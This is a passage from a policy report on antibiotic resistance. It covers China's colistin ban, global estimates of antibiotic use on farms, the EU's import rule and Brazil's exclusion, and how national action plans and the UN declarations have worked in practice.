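The evidence was unusually specific. Anderson's warnings in Britain concerned many drugs and several kinds of resistance, while the discovery of mcr-1 linked one gene to one drug that farmers used heavily and doctors hardly used. The evidence also came from China's own scientists. Bioscience Today names Jianzhong Shen of China Agricultural University as leader of the team whose work supported the ban, and UKRI says the researchers worked closely with the government. UKRI has an interest in showing that its money changed policy, but the ministry decided to review the drug soon after the discovery, which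 supports UKRI's account.

China also had its own patients to protect. Carbapenem-resistant infections were already a serious problem in its hospitals, and the government approved colistin for medical use in January 2017, three months before the ban took full effect. Continued use on farms would have threatened a drug that Chinese doctors were just beginning to need. When so much of the benefit of a restriction stays at home, a government can act without trusting other countries to do the same.

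The ministry could act on a few manufacturers without persuading millions of farmers, just as the FDA had needed the consent of only 26 companies. Eight of the world's ten largest makers of colistin for animals were Chinese, according to market research that Liu and colleagues cite. Concentration can also help an industry resist regulation, but this industry was small. Chinese sales of colistin premix were worth only $71.5 million in 2015. Even if pigs had eaten all of it, it would have added little more than a tenth of a cent to the cost of a kilogram of pork.

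Farmers gave up less than the phrase "growth-promoter ban" suggests, because they could switch to other growth promoters until 2020 and could still use colistin to prevent and treat disease. Since 2020 they have had alternatives, and *Solutions to the Dilemma of Antibiotics Use in Livestock and Poultry Farming* lists plant oils, acids and enzymes among them. It is less clear how the cost of these compares with that of colistin, so cheap substitutes explain the 2017 ban better than the wider 2020 ban.

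Central authority was probably the main reason China moved quickly once the government had decided to act. The ministry could cancel a drug's approval by announcement, while the FDA expected years of hearings. But authority alone does not explain the decision, because the ministry had the same power while colistin use was growing. The ministry also took more than two years after the colistin ban to announce the end of other growth promoters, where no discovery had been as alarming as mcr-1.

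### Treatment, exports and other countries' bans

Colistin remained legal in China for treating sick animals and controlling disease in herds, and its use in hospitals created a new source of selection for resistance. Walsh expected resistance to fall in the community but rise in hospitals. In an editorial reported by Infectious Disease News, the infectious disease specialists David van Duin and David Paterson said they feared that farmers would start using cheap copies of newer medical antibiotics, and urged China to ban this before it happened.

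The ban also applied only to use within China. In 2015 China exported 480 tonnes of colistin to the European Union and 700 tonnes to North America. After the ban, manufacturers that had lost much of their home market could still sell the drug abroad. MRCVSonline's *Thousands of tonnes of colistin ‘shipped to farms’ in 10 countries* quotes Walsh calling the use of colistin in poultry farming "complete and utter madness". Such exports allow leakage, in which a restricted activity moves to places that don't restrict it. Resistant bacteria that emerge abroad can then return through travel and trade.

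Other governments have since closed some of those markets. *Prevalence of colistin-resistant Escherichia coli in foods and food-producing animals* lists new limits on farm use in Brazil and South Africa in 2016, Thailand in 2017, Japan and Vietnam in 2018, and India, Indonesia, Malaysia and Argentina in 2019. The discovery of mcr-1 gave all of them the same reason to act, so it is hard to tell how many were following China's example. Some have gone further than China. Vietnam set a deadline of 1 January 2026 for ending all preventive use of antibiotics in livestock, according to *Colistin Resistance in Gram-Negative Bacteria*, while China's 2020 rules still allowed it.

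## Farm antibiotic use in other countries and Europe's import rule

Most governments now report that their farmers have stopped using antibiotics as growth promoters. Researchers still expect antibiotic use on the world's farms to rise in the coming decades, because farmers will raise more animals and continue using the drugs to prevent and treat disease. Most of the increase is likely to be in Asia. In September 2026 the European Union began applying its growth-promoter ban to imports, and Brazil, the world's largest exporter of beef and poultry, lost access to the European market.

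### Estimates of world use

Few governments publish figures on farm antibiotics, so researchers fill the gaps with models. *Global trends in antimicrobial use in food-producing animals* (Mulchandani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses recent national figures for the 42 countries where it found them, mostly from sales records. It combines these with livestock data to estimate use in 187 other countries and territories, then adjusts the results to match continental averages from the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH), an intergovernmental body that surveys governments every year. The paper estimates total use in cattle, sheep, chickens and pigs at 99,502 tonnes in 2020, with a plausible range of about 69,000 to 198,000 tonnes.

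Extrapolation can produce odd results for single countries. The model ranked Australia as the world's fifth-largest user, although Australia had published no figures since 2010. Australian officials and a veterinary consultant called the model "neither reliable nor accurate" in *Response to “Global trends in antimicrobial use in food-producing animals”* (Ellis, Coombe and colleagues, 2024). They had an interest in their country's ranking, but Mulchandani and colleagues had acknowledged that the estimate might miss recent Australian efforts.

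*The future of antibiotic use in livestock* (Acosta, Tirkaso and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), started from WOAH's figures for 2019. It assumed that countries with no reported data use as much antibiotic per kilogram of animal as their neighbours that do report. The other two studies in the series are older. The review *Antimicrobial Resistance and Food Animals* gives the main figures from the first, by Van Boeckel and colleagues (2015). The second, *Global Trends in Antimicrobial Use in Food Animals from 2017 to 2030* (Tiseo, Huber and colleagues, 2020), used sales data from 41 countries.

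WOAH's *Annual Report on Antimicrobial Agents Intended for Use in Animals* (2025) adds up the figures that 107 governments and territories reported for 2022. It doesn't model figures for the countries missing from the data.

| Source | Estimated use, tonnes | Projected use, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Van Boeckel and colleagues | 63,151 (2010) | 105,596 (2030) |
| Tiseo and colleagues | – | 104,079 (2030) |
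| Mulchandani and colleagues | 99,502 (2020) | 107,472 (2030) |
| Acosta and colleagues | 110,777 (2019) | 131,411 (2030), 143,481 (2040) |
| WOAH | 70,648 (2022) | – |

The WOAH total is the lowest of the recent figures mainly because so many countries are missing from it. The 107 participants have 71 percent of the world's farm animals by weight. If the other 29 percent received antibiotics at the same rate, the world total would be about 99,500 tonnes, almost exactly what Mulchandani and colleagues estimated for 2020. This agreement gives only limited support to either figure, because they had fitted their model to WOAH's averages.

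The first three projections for 2030 are also close to one another, but they imply very different growth. Van Boeckel and colleagues expected use to rise by 67 percent in twenty years, while Mulchandani and colleagues expected a rise of only 8 percent in ten, because they put current use much higher. Both the data and the methods changed between the estimates of 63,151 tonnes for 2010 and 99,502 tonnes for 2020, so the difference does not measure ten years' growth.

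### Adjusting for the weight of animals

Researchers compare countries with different numbers of animals using milligrams of antibiotic per kilogram of livestock, the same kind of rate as in the European sales figures. How they estimate the livestock's weight can change the result a good deal.

Suppose a farm has 50 young pigs of 20 kilograms and 50 grown pigs of 100 kilograms, and uses 600 grams of antibiotics in a year. Together the pigs weigh 6,000 kilograms, so the rate is 100 milligrams per kilogram. If a statistician counts every pig at its slaughter weight, the herd's weight rises to 10,000 kilograms and the rate falls to 60. Acosta and colleagues think the usual method overstates animals' weight in this way, so they use separate weights for young and adult animals. Their method puts North America's rate about 52 percent higher for the same antibiotic use. It also raises their world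 total from 99,414 to 110,777 tonnes, because they use these rates to estimate use in countries that don't report it.

The rate and the total can also move in opposite directions. A country with a million tonnes of livestock and a rate of 100 milligrams per kilogram uses 100 tonnes of antibiotics. If demand for meat increases its livestock to 1.3 million tonnes while better farming lowers the rate by 10 percent, to 90 milligrams, it uses 117 tonnes, which is 17 percent more. Although the rate is the fairer measure of how careful farmers are, the total better reflects what drives resistance.

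Most of the recent improvement has been in the rate. Among the 85 participants that sent WOAH figures for every year from 2020 to 2022, the rate fell by 5 percent, from 102 to 97 milligrams per kilogram. It fell by 23 percent in Europe and 2 percent in Asia and the Pacific. According to Vet Candy's *WOAH's 2026 State of the World's Animal Health Report Is Out*, use fell by another 4 percent between 2022 and 2024.

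Reporting errors could produce changes this small. In 2024 WOAH published a 179 percent increase for Africa, which it later traced to faults in how some countries collected and reported their data. The corrected figures show a 52 percent rise when measured from 2019, but a 20 percent fall when measured from 2020.

### Where use is likely to grow

Acosta and colleagues expect nearly all the growth to 2040 in Asia, South America and Africa.

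| Region | Projected use in 2040, tonnes | Change from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia and the Pacific | 92,687 | +41.1% |
| South America | 27,197 | +19.6% |
| Africa | 8,173 | +40.8% |
| North America | 7,922 | −3.1% |
| Europe | 7,501 | +0.6% |

Africa's percentage increase is almost as high as Asia's, but it starts from a very low base, and Asia accounts for more than four-fifths of the additional tonnes. Mulchandani and colleagues estimate that China used about a third of the world total in 2020, followed by Brazil, India and the United States. They expect the fastest growth in Pakistan, at 44 percent by 2030.

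The FAO-led projection shows what would happen if farmers kept using antibiotics at the 2019 rate while herds grew with population and income, and it does not forecast government policy. Acosta and colleagues also calculated that if farmers everywhere cut their rate by 30 percent, the world would still use 100,437 tonnes in 2040, only 9 percent less than in 2019, because growth in herds would cancel most of the reduction. Halving the rate would reduce use to 71,741 tonnes. At the United Nations in 2024, governments promised to reduce farm use meaningfully by 2030. Without new measures, use that year is projected to be 19 percent above the 2019 level.

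### Who still uses growth promoters

The number of countries that report using growth promoters has fallen, though more slowly in recent years. Euromeat News' *Antibiotics still used to boost animal growth, says OIE* (OIE is WOAH's former abbreviation) described a drop from 60 countries to 45 between two early rounds of the survey. In the 2025 report, 34 of 157 participants, or 22 percent, said their farmers used antimicrobials for growth, and another 11 did not know. Figures that Vet Candy reported in 2026 put the share at 19 percent. In November 2026, WOAH's director general, Soubeyran, still put it at one in five members in *Stop using antibiotics to fatten livestock*.

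About four-fifths of the 34 countries were in the Americas or in Asia and the Pacific, and 19 had no law on the subject. They most often named bacitracin, tylosin and avilamycin. Eleven still used virginiamycin, which the EU withdrew in 1999, and one used avoparcin, the drug that prompted Denmark's first ban.

Twelve countries used at least one antibiotic from the group that WHO considers most important for people. Eight of them fed animals colistin, down from 13 countries in 2016. The share of members using drugs from this group fell from at least 11 percent in the previous report, according to The Dairy Site's *WOAH reports rise in antimicrobial use in animals*, to 7 percent in the 2025 report. The decline is encouraging, but all of WOAH's members had promised about a decade earlier to phase out the use of such drugs for growth promotion.

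WOAH does not say which countries these are. Governments send their data in confidence, and by January 2025 only 39 members had chosen to make theirs public. More governments probably take part because their data is confidential, but confidentiality also protects a government that breaks its promise from pressure by neighbours, customers and its own citizens.

Soubeyran also cites a WOAH estimate that countries with growth promotion use nearly 50 percent more antibiotics than countries that have ended it. If growth promotion accounted for the whole difference, ending it could cut their use by about a third, but the real effect is probably smaller. A country that still allows growth promoters may also have fewer vets and looser rules on other uses, and farmers can keep buying many of the same products for disease prevention, as American farmers did after 2017.

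### Whether bans push antibiotic use abroad

A ban can fail through leakage if meat production moves to countries where farmers use antibiotics more freely. Total antibiotic use might then stay the same or even rise, although it falls in the country with the ban. This can happen on a large scale only if the ban makes domestic meat noticeably more expensive. Denmark's ban added only about 1 percent to the cost of a pig, which gave producers little reason to move.

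The quantities also make leakage unlikely to be the main cause of growth. The FAO-led figures imply that European farms used about 7,500 tonnes of antibiotics in 2019 and that Asian use will rise by about 27,000 tonnes by 2040. If every farm animal in Europe moved to Asia, the move would account for little more than a quarter of that increase at the European rate of antibiotic use, and just over half at twice that rate. Only a small part of Europe's livestock farming could plausibly move because of rules on antibiotics.

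Rising demand for meat explains the growth more easily. As incomes and populations grow, people eat more meat and farmers raise more animals. Van Boeckel and colleagues attributed about a third of the increase they expected by 2030 to a shift in middle-income countries from smaller farms to large intensive ones that use antibiotics routinely. Both trends would have occurred without any ban in Europe.

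However, none of these projections can rule out leakage. Acosta and colleagues calculate herd growth from population and income and hold the rate of antibiotic use constant, so they assume that demand causes the growth. A proper test would compare each country's antibiotic use and meat trade before and after its trading partners imposed bans. Mulchandani and colleagues point out that WOAH's regional totals can't be used for this, and that six of the ten largest meat producers publish no national figures. The six are Brazil, Russia, Mexico, Argentina, India and Vietnam.

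China's figures offer a rough check on whether a fall in one country's farm antibiotic use moves that use elsewhere. China's reported use fell from 44,186 tonnes in 2016 to 29,774 tonnes in 2018. If the use had moved, the total for other countries should have risen. WOAH's world total fell by about 22,800 tonnes, which means the total for other countries fell by about 8,400 tonnes. This is only weak evidence against large-scale leakage, because the set of reporting countries changed between years. China's reported use then rose again, to 32,763 tonnes by 2020.

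Displacement from one drug to another is easier to document. Mulchandani and colleagues cite British figures, apparently for poultry, in which medically important antibiotics fell from 94 tonnes in 2013 to 14 tonnes in 2017 while ionophores rose from 209 tonnes to 281, so the combined total hardly changed. This was still a gain for patients, because doctors don't use ionophores. China's exports of colistin after its ban are more troubling, because patients need that drug.

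Trade can also encourage countries to restrain antibiotic use. Thailand required vets to approve antibiotics in feed from 2018 and added voluntary certificates for meat from animals raised without antibiotics or with responsible use, partly to attract foreign buyers. Soubeyran reports that Thai livestock use more than halved between 2017 and 2019. Yet Mulchandani and colleagues estimated that Thailand had the world's highest rate of use in 2020, at 338 milligrams per kilogram, compared with 4 in Norway. Thai use may have started extremely high, or the model may have missed much of the decline.

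### How Europe's import rule works

The EU's ban on growth promoters left European farmers competing with imported meat from animals that had received them. Article 118 of Regulation 2019/6, the EU's law on veterinary medicines, was meant to end this. It bars imports of animals and animal products if farmers gave the animals antimicrobials to promote growth or increase yield, or gave them any drug on the EU's list of those reserved for treating people.

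Border inspectors cannot enforce the first condition by testing meat. As with medicated feed, finding the drug doesn't show why the farmer used it, and any traces may be gone by slaughter. Under rules the EU adopted in 2023, the exporting country's government therefore has to send the European Commission evidence and guarantees that its exports comply. The Commission then lists the country for particular products, such as beef, poultry or honey, and EU members may admit those products only from listed countries. A country can also qualify by promising to make its exports only from animals or ingredients from the EU or another approved country, as Singapore does for several kinds of meat. Wild animals, including wild-caught fish, are exempt.

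The European Commission published its first list in October 2024 and set it to take effect on 3 September 2026, giving exporters time to prepare. A revised list in June 2026 added 21 countries and territories that had since supplied the evidence, including India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Several of the 21 gained access for only one product. Burkina Faso and Benin, for example, may send only honey.

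The guarantees cover only what a country sends to Europe. The United States is on the list for beef, pork and poultry, although its farmers may still make animals grow with antibiotics that doctors don't need. An exporter can keep one group of farms free of growth promoters for European customers and change nothing for everyone else. The rule also lets foreign farmers who sell to Europe use antibiotics routinely to prevent disease, which the EU has forbidden its own farmers to do since 2022.

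### Brazil's exclusion

On 12 May 2026 a committee of experts from EU member states endorsed a revised list without Brazil. According to Corlin's *EU to ban Brazilian meat imports from September*, the vote was unanimous, and Brazil was the first country to lose its place. The Commission adopted the list on 4 June. The earlier version had included Brazil for beef, horse meat, poultry, farmed fish, honey and sausage casings made from animal intestines. The Commission removed all of these products because it had received no information guaranteeing that Brazil would meet the requirements by September. It did not need to show that any shipment had broken the rule.

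Brazil had reason to take the decision seriously. *EU Formally Bans Brazilian Meat From September Over Antimicrobial Rules* (Silva Santos, 2026) valued the trade at about $1.8 billion a year. The country was also a difficult case for any system that relies on documents. Mulchandani and colleagues estimated that Brazil was the world's second-largest user of farm antibiotics, and noted in 2023 that it published no figures on use and still largely lacked a legal framework for it.

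The timing exposed the EU to a charge of protectionism. Its trade agreement with Mercosur (Brazil, Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay) had provisionally come into force on 1 May, less than two weeks before the vote. European farmers had fiercely opposed the agreement because they feared competition from producers with lower standards. Excluding Brazil, Mercosur's largest meat exporter, restored some of the protection they had lost under the agreement. A Commission spokesperson, Eva Hrncirova, replied that "Trade agreements do not change our rules" and that European farmers and foreign exporters both had to follow them.

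The record mostly supports the Commission. The EU had set the September deadline in 2024, long before the agreement took effect. The revised list still allowed Argentina, Paraguay and Uruguay to export beef, which would be odd if the measure were designed to keep out South American beef. The EU had also negotiated quotas and safeguards for sensitive products, so it had other ways to protect its farmers. Politics may still have affected how patient the EU was with Brazil. European farmers gained from the rule whatever officials intended, though it could still serve a real health purpose.

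Talks continued through the summer. On 31 August a Commission spokeswoman called them constructive and said exports could resume once Brazil demonstrated compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU decides to suspend imports of Brazilian meat from Thursday* (2026). An audit of poultry and honey was due to finish on 4 September, but the Commission gave no date for lifting the suspension.

The suspension took effect on 3 September. The Associated Press's *Brazil considers reciprocal measures after EU halts imports of Brazilian goods* (2026) reported that the government and exporters were scrambling to respond, and that retaliation against European goods was among the options. Brazil could also ban antibiotic growth promoters nationwide, set up a separate supply for Europe, or sell the meat to less demanding buyers. Only a national ban would change how Brazilian farmers raise animals for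 other markets, but a separate supply would also satisfy Article 118.

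## The 2015 Global Action Plan and the national plans it produced

The European Union could shut out Brazilian meat until Brazil proved that it met the rules, but WHO has no comparable power over its members. The Global Action Plan on Antimicrobial Resistance that they adopted in 2015 is voluntary. Almost every government has since written a national action plan, but only about a fifth report that theirs is fully funded and fully in operation.

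### What governments agreed to

WHO had already hosted discussions among antibiotic experts from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, but these led to no coordinated action between countries. Its 2001 Global Strategy for Containment of Antimicrobial Resistance also had little effect. Until 2014, WHO's resolutions on the subject only urged members to act and set no deadlines.

In May 2015, governments at the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's members, adopted resolution WHA68.7. It gave each country two years to produce a national plan in line with the global one, a commitment that outsiders could check.

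The global plan has five objectives: to raise awareness of resistance, improve surveillance and research, prevent infections, make better use of antimicrobials in people and animals, and increase investment in new drugs, vaccines and other tools. It lists 31 actions for governments under these objectives, such as controlling how companies promote antimicrobials. The plan follows the One Health principle that governments should manage human, animal, plant and environmental health together. In the foreword, WHO warned of a "post-antibiotic era" in which common infections could once again kill.

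The plan has no numerical targets. One measure of success was to be how much human antibiotic consumption fell, with allowance for countries that needed more of the drugs, but governments did not agree on how large the fall should be. The plan also has no legal force, penalties or regular funding. Political scientists call such arrangements soft governance.

A country could meet the 2017 deadline with a very short plan. *A review of national action plans on antimicrobial resistance* notes that Belgium's plan ran to five pages, the Czech Republic's to eight and Bangladesh's to twelve. How thoroughly a plan covered the objectives was unrelated to the country's income.

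### Three goals that usually conflict

An international agreement solves a problem only if it demands enough to matter, enough countries join, and those countries do what they promised. Achieving all three is hard. If the demands are costly and binding, governments that don't intend to meet them will stay out. If the demands are weak, governments will join and comply, but little will change. If the demands are strong but voluntary, governments may join and then do nothing.

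The political scientists Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi (2024) argue that AMR largely escapes this trade-off because of how governments decide whether to act. In their account, some governments will act whatever others do, including Britain, which started on its national plan before it had any sign that other countries would follow. Others will never act without payment or penalties. In between are conditional contributors, which will do their share if they see enough others doing theirs.

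Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi expect many countries to be conditional contributors on AMR because, like Sandler and Arce, they class it as a weaker-link good. A voluntary agreement suits such countries because joining carries little risk. A government that learns that others aren't following the agreement can back out with little loss.

Suppose there are ten countries. The first will act even if no one else does, the second needs to see one other country acting, the third needs to see two, and so on up to the tenth, which needs nine. Once the first country acts, the second follows, then the third, until all ten have joined without anyone paying or threatening them.

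Now suppose the second country can't act because it has too few trained officials to run a programme. The first still acts, but the third needs to see two countries acting and sees only one, so it doesn't act, and neither do the seven after it. One country acts instead of ten, although the other nine are as willing as before. If a donor paid for the second country's officials, all ten would act.

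A real cascade would be sturdier if several countries were willing to act early, but it would still depend on what governments believe about one another. If the second country falsely reported that it was acting, the other eight would join anyway, and some might leave when they found out.

### Evidence from 191 countries

Fewer than 15 percent of WHO's members had begun work on a national plan before 2015, but 75 percent had adopted one by 2021. Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi found that countries were more likely to adopt a plan when more countries in their region already had one. A 10 percent increase in the share of other countries in the region with plans was associated with a 3 to 6 percent higher likelihood of adoption the next year.

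A cascade would produce this pattern, but so would a shared deadline. Every country had been asked for a plan by May 2017, so neighbours could have finished theirs at about the same time without influencing one another.

Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi studied whether the plans affected antibiotic consumption, using data from 191 countries from 2000 to 2018. They used fixed-effects regressions, which compare each country with its own past and remove changes that affected all countries in the same year. If a country's use stays at 20 doses per thousand people per day after it starts carrying out its plan, while use elsewhere rises from 20 to 21, the method estimates that the plan lowered the country's use by about 5 percent.

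The actual estimate was also a reduction of about 5 percent for each year of implementation. Countries that had adopted a plan but not started implementing it showed no clear reduction. Most of the fall in consumption after 2015 came in high-use countries. Consumption rose slightly in most low-use countries, where many patients still lack antibiotics.

The study also tested whether governments were holding back in the hope that others would act. It found that heavy users of antibiotics were more likely to carry out their plans. Holding back would have produced the opposite pattern, because heavy users have the most to give up. The main obstacle was weak administration, which the study measured by how far a state appoints officials for their connections instead of their skills. Cameroon adopted a plan in 2018 and meant to implement it by 2020, but the plan had no yearly timetable or clear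 source of money, and it was not carried out. The finding on administration is less secure than the one on consumption, because it lost statistical significance when the researchers added certain other variables or used a different index of administrative quality.

### How far to trust the 5 percent

Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi's result is better read as showing that antibiotic use was about 5 percent lower in the years when a country was implementing its plan than it would otherwise have been. The main variable in their regressions records only whether a country was implementing its plan in a given year. They describe the effect as 5 percent for every year of implementation, which sounds like a fall that grows over time. The difference is large, since a 5 percent reduction that compounded for ten years would cut use by 40 percent.

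The study also covers only a short period after the plans began, because most countries adopted them in 2016 or later and the consumption data end in 2018. Those data come from a model that fills gaps for countries with poor records, so some of the changes after 2015 are estimates. The information on implementation comes from governments' own reports. However, the result held when the researchers allowed for each country's existing trend, which makes it less likely that the result arose because governments wrote plans when antibiotic use was already falling.

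The 16 percent rise in consumption across 67 countries between 2016 and 2023 is discouraging, although population growth explains part of it and use might have risen further without the plans. Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi had projected that by 2030 about 60 percent of countries would be using less than 13.1 doses per thousand people per day, the middle of the range in 2015. They projected that the share would be 75 percent if every country with a plan carried it out. Progress on that scale would need a much larger effect than a single drop of 5 percent.

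In *An assessment of antimicrobial resistance national action plans*, O'Neill, Wei and colleagues (2025) used recorded retail sales of antibiotics, rather than modelled consumption, in 68 high- and middle-income countries from 2014 to mid-2023. They compared countries that had adopted plans with countries that hadn't yet or never did. Total sales did not fall after adoption. The central estimate was a rise, though it could have been due to chance. This fits the earlier finding that adopting a plan achieves nothing by itself.

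They then separated good plans from poor ones, using scores that other researchers had given each plan for its design, implementation tools and monitoring arrangements. Even above-average plans had no clear effect on total sales, but they were associated with a better mix of drugs. The share of Access antibiotics, the first choice for common infections, rose by about 3 percentage points compared with countries that had poor plans or none, and the share of Watch antibiotics fell by about the same amount. Countries with good plans also sold less azithromycin, an antibiotic that doctors often misused against Covid-19, in the first year of the pandemic.

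The improvement in the mix of drugs appeared only about seven years after adoption and came mainly from Germany and Switzerland, the first two countries with good plans, so it may reflect something else those countries did. The main analysis also leaves out hospitals, where stewardship is easier to organise, so it could have missed some of the plans' effects. For now, there is weak evidence that national plans reduce the total amount of antibiotics people take, and only slightly stronger evidence that good plans improve the choice of drugs.

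### How countries grade themselves

Governments learn about one another's progress mainly from TrACSS, a yearly survey in which countries grade themselves. The Quadripartite, made up of WHO, FAO, WOAH and the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), runs the survey. Officials answer some questions with yes or no and others with a grade from A (lowest) to E (highest), and anyone can read the answers online. In the rounds that Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi used, A meant that a country had no national plan, B that it was writing one, and C that it had adopted one. D required a budget and an operational plan, and E required funding, monitoring and the involvement of all relevant sectors.

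The self-assessment process can be quick. WHO Nepal's *Stakeholders finalize Nepal's 2026 AMR self-assessment survey responses* (2026) describes a one-day workshop in June at which more than 30 representatives from health, animal, food and environmental bodies reviewed the country's progress.

In 2026, 173 of the 183 countries that answered the survey reported having developed a plan, compared with 79 in 2017, according to WHO. But only 22 percent, about 40 countries, reported both the necessary funding and full implementation. Other counts differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. The 2024 figures below come from WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH's *Implementing the global action plan on antimicrobial resistance* (2025), and the 2022 figure from Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi.

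| Share of countries | Year | What they had reported |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of those with a plan (111 of 159) | 2022 | Grade D or E in any survey so far |
| 67% of those answering | 2024 | A plan in the course of implementation |
| 29% of those answering (54 of 186) | 2024 | A plan with costs, a budget and monitoring |
| 22% | 2026 | The necessary funding and full implementation |
| 10% of those answering (18 of 186) | 2024 | Money set aside for the plan in the national budget |

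The 2022 count is high because any country that had once reported a budget and an operational plan stayed in it, whatever happened later. The 22 percent includes only countries that had completed the work. *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that a draft agreement for a ministerial meeting in Abuja, Nigeria, in December 2026 describes only about 10 percent of national plans as adequately financed. This is probably the lowest of the figures, the 2024 count of countries with money in the national budget. If so, it is too pessimistic, because a government can also pay for the work from its ordinary health and farming budgets.

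The figures of 10 and 22 percent, two years apart, do not show that the share of funded plans doubled, because the questions were different and the Quadripartite had made large changes to the survey in 2025. Comparisons between earlier rounds have the same problem. Drake, Sassoon and colleagues (2026), in *Country governance of antimicrobial resistance (AMR) surveillance*, found that countries' average grade for their national plans fell slightly between 2019 and 2024, but the grades had also become harder to earn, so a country could have dropped a grade without doing any less.

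Grades on most other subjects barely changed. Drake and colleagues looked at 15 surveillance-related indicators and found clear progress on four: surveillance of resistance in people, surveillance in animals, and two kinds of rules on animal drugs. Poorer countries were catching up with richer ones, and South-East Asia made the strongest gains.

### Self-grades and outside assessments

Nobody verifies the answers governments give to TrACSS, and governments have a reason to overstate their progress. *Coverage of policies to improve antimicrobial stewardship in human medicine* (Zay Ya, Lambiris and colleagues, 2024) put similar questions to 352 public health experts in 118 low- and middle-income countries in 2021 and compared their answers with what governments had reported in the 2020–21 survey.

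| Measure | Countries with it, according to governments | Countries with it, according to experts |
|---|---|---|
| National action plan | 86% | 67% |
| Laws or policies restricting access to antimicrobials | 86% | 64% |
| Training for health professionals | 96% | 58% |
| National system for monitoring antimicrobial use | 67% | 10% |

Some of the difference may come from the expert survey itself. Only a quarter of those invited completed it, there were about three experts per country on average, and some may not have known about a plan or system that existed. The two surveys also covered slightly different sets of countries. But the experts gave lower figures on all four measures, and most of them worked on AMR or infectious diseases, so a national training programme they hadn't heard of was probably not reaching many doctors.

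Practice also differs from the law. Experts in 72 percent of the countries said that the law required a prescription for antibiotics, but experts in 74 percent said that people could get the drugs without one. *Antimicrobial resistance*, a statement from WHO's Eastern Mediterranean office (EMRO), reports that many countries in the region regulate antimicrobial sales but only a few implement the rules well.

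Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi defend their use of the self-grades by arguing that case studies of individual countries show no systematic misreporting. The experts' answers are a reason to doubt this. If governments exaggerate, some countries that the study counted as implementing their plans were not. Random errors like these would usually make a real effect look smaller, so they don't explain the 5 percent. But exaggeration could explain it if the governments that exaggerated were those whose antibiotic use was falling for other reasons.

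WHO already has a stricter check of countries' readiness for health emergencies. *Joint External Evaluation* describes how a country first grades itself and then invites about 8 to 12 international experts, who spend a week reviewing the grades with officials and visiting sites. Drake and colleagues suggest something similar for TrACSS. But such visits cost more than a questionnaire and can't take place in every country every year.

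A more recent assessment by Chen and colleagues covered 193 countries. According to EMJ's *AMR Governance Improving, But Resistance Still Rising*, governance has improved, but awareness campaigns, infection prevention and long-term planning remain weak worldwide.

### Who pays

WHO, FAO, UNEP and WOAH cite an estimate that treating resistant infections could cost up to $412 billion a year if governments don't address the problem. Each country has to work out for itself what its national plan will cost to carry out, and in 2024 fewer than a third reported having a plan with costs, a budget and monitoring.

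In 2024, 42 percent of low-income countries reported such a plan, compared with 12 percent of upper-middle-income countries. Yet none of the 73 low- and lower-middle-income countries that answered had set money aside for its plan in the national budget. Of the 18 countries that had, 16 were rich. Many of the poorer countries probably budgeted their plans with donors in mind.

Donors have not offered much. The AMR Multi-Partner Trust Fund, which pools their contributions, has raised $35 million so far, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *A year of multisectoral AMR action*. The fund has supported programmes in 14 countries and planned to add seven more in 2026. Even if the whole sum had gone to the first 14, they would have received an average of only $2.5 million each over several years.

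Britain's Fleming Fund was far larger. The government committed up to £475 million to it for the ten years to March 2026, to help more than 20 countries in Africa and Asia track resistance. Drake and colleagues compared these countries with others eligible for aid. Between 2019 and 2024, the supported countries improved more in monitoring resistance in people, and were about 25 percent more likely than expected to report basing decisions on data about resistance in animals. They did not make more progress on their national plans as a whole. The countries graded themselves, and the gains were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between countries.

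The Fleming Fund ended in 2026. It had paid for laboratories and surveillance in countries that had little of either, and according to its website it also funded TrACSS. Its end therefore threatens both poorer countries' ability to act and the information that conditional contributors rely on. The UN bodies that might have made up some of the loss are also "plagued by budget cuts", according to Fletcher.

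When governments approved a second global plan in May 2026, to run until 2036, Colombia's delegation told them that they had to turn global strategies into "real capacities at national level", as Health Policy Watch's *WHA Member States Approve Antimicrobial Resistance Strategy After Resolving Tech Transfer Debate* reports. Some experts would replace the voluntary system with a binding treaty. Heinzel and Koenig-Archibugi doubt that penalties would add much, because they found little sign of governments deliberately breaking their promises, and harsh penalties could discourage countries from joining. They see more value in a treaty that obliged rich countries to help pay for poorer countries' laboratories, surveillance and infection control. Only 23 percent of the 211 environmental treaties in a collection they cite provide for technical or financial help.

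## The UN declarations of 2016 and 2024 and the agencies that carry them out

Health ministers adopted the 2015 plan, but much of the work depended on finance and agriculture ministries, which had made no commitments. In September 2016 governments took antibiotic resistance to the UN General Assembly, which had previously held high-level meetings on only three health problems: HIV, chronic diseases and Ebola. The declaration they adopted had no numerical targets. A second declaration, in September 2024, had several, although negotiators removed the figure from a proposed cut in antibiotic use on farms. Neither declaration is legally binding.

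### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2016 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | No target | 10% fewer deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 2030, from 4.95 million in 2019 |
| Antibiotics for people | Better stewardship, no figure | At least 70% of world use to be Access drugs by 2030 |
| Antibiotics on farms | Better regulation, no figure | A "meaningful" reduction by 2030, no figure |
| National plans | Every country to write one | At least 60% of countries to have funded plans by 2030 |
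| International money | A general promise to raise funds | $100 million to get work started |
| Infection prevention | General support | Basic water and sanitation in all health facilities by 2030 |
| Scientific advice | A temporary group of agencies and experts | An independent panel, to start in 2025 |
| Follow-up | A report from the Secretary-General | Another high-level meeting in 2029 |

The promised cut in deaths is less demanding than it looks. Ten percent off the 2019 figure leaves about 4.46 million deaths a year. A newer edition of the same modelling puts deaths in 2021 at 4.71 million, which is already almost half the promised cut. Some of that drop may be real, because people caught fewer other infections during the pandemic, and some may come from changes in the model. Governments could also save enough lives to reach the target through vaccines and clean water, without any restraint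 in how they use antibiotics.

The targets for deaths and Access drugs apply to the world as a whole and set no share for each country, so nobody can show that a particular government has failed.

The money is modest. Spread over the 73 poorer countries that answered the 2024 self-assessment survey, $100 million comes to about $1.4 million each.

### How the farm target lost its number

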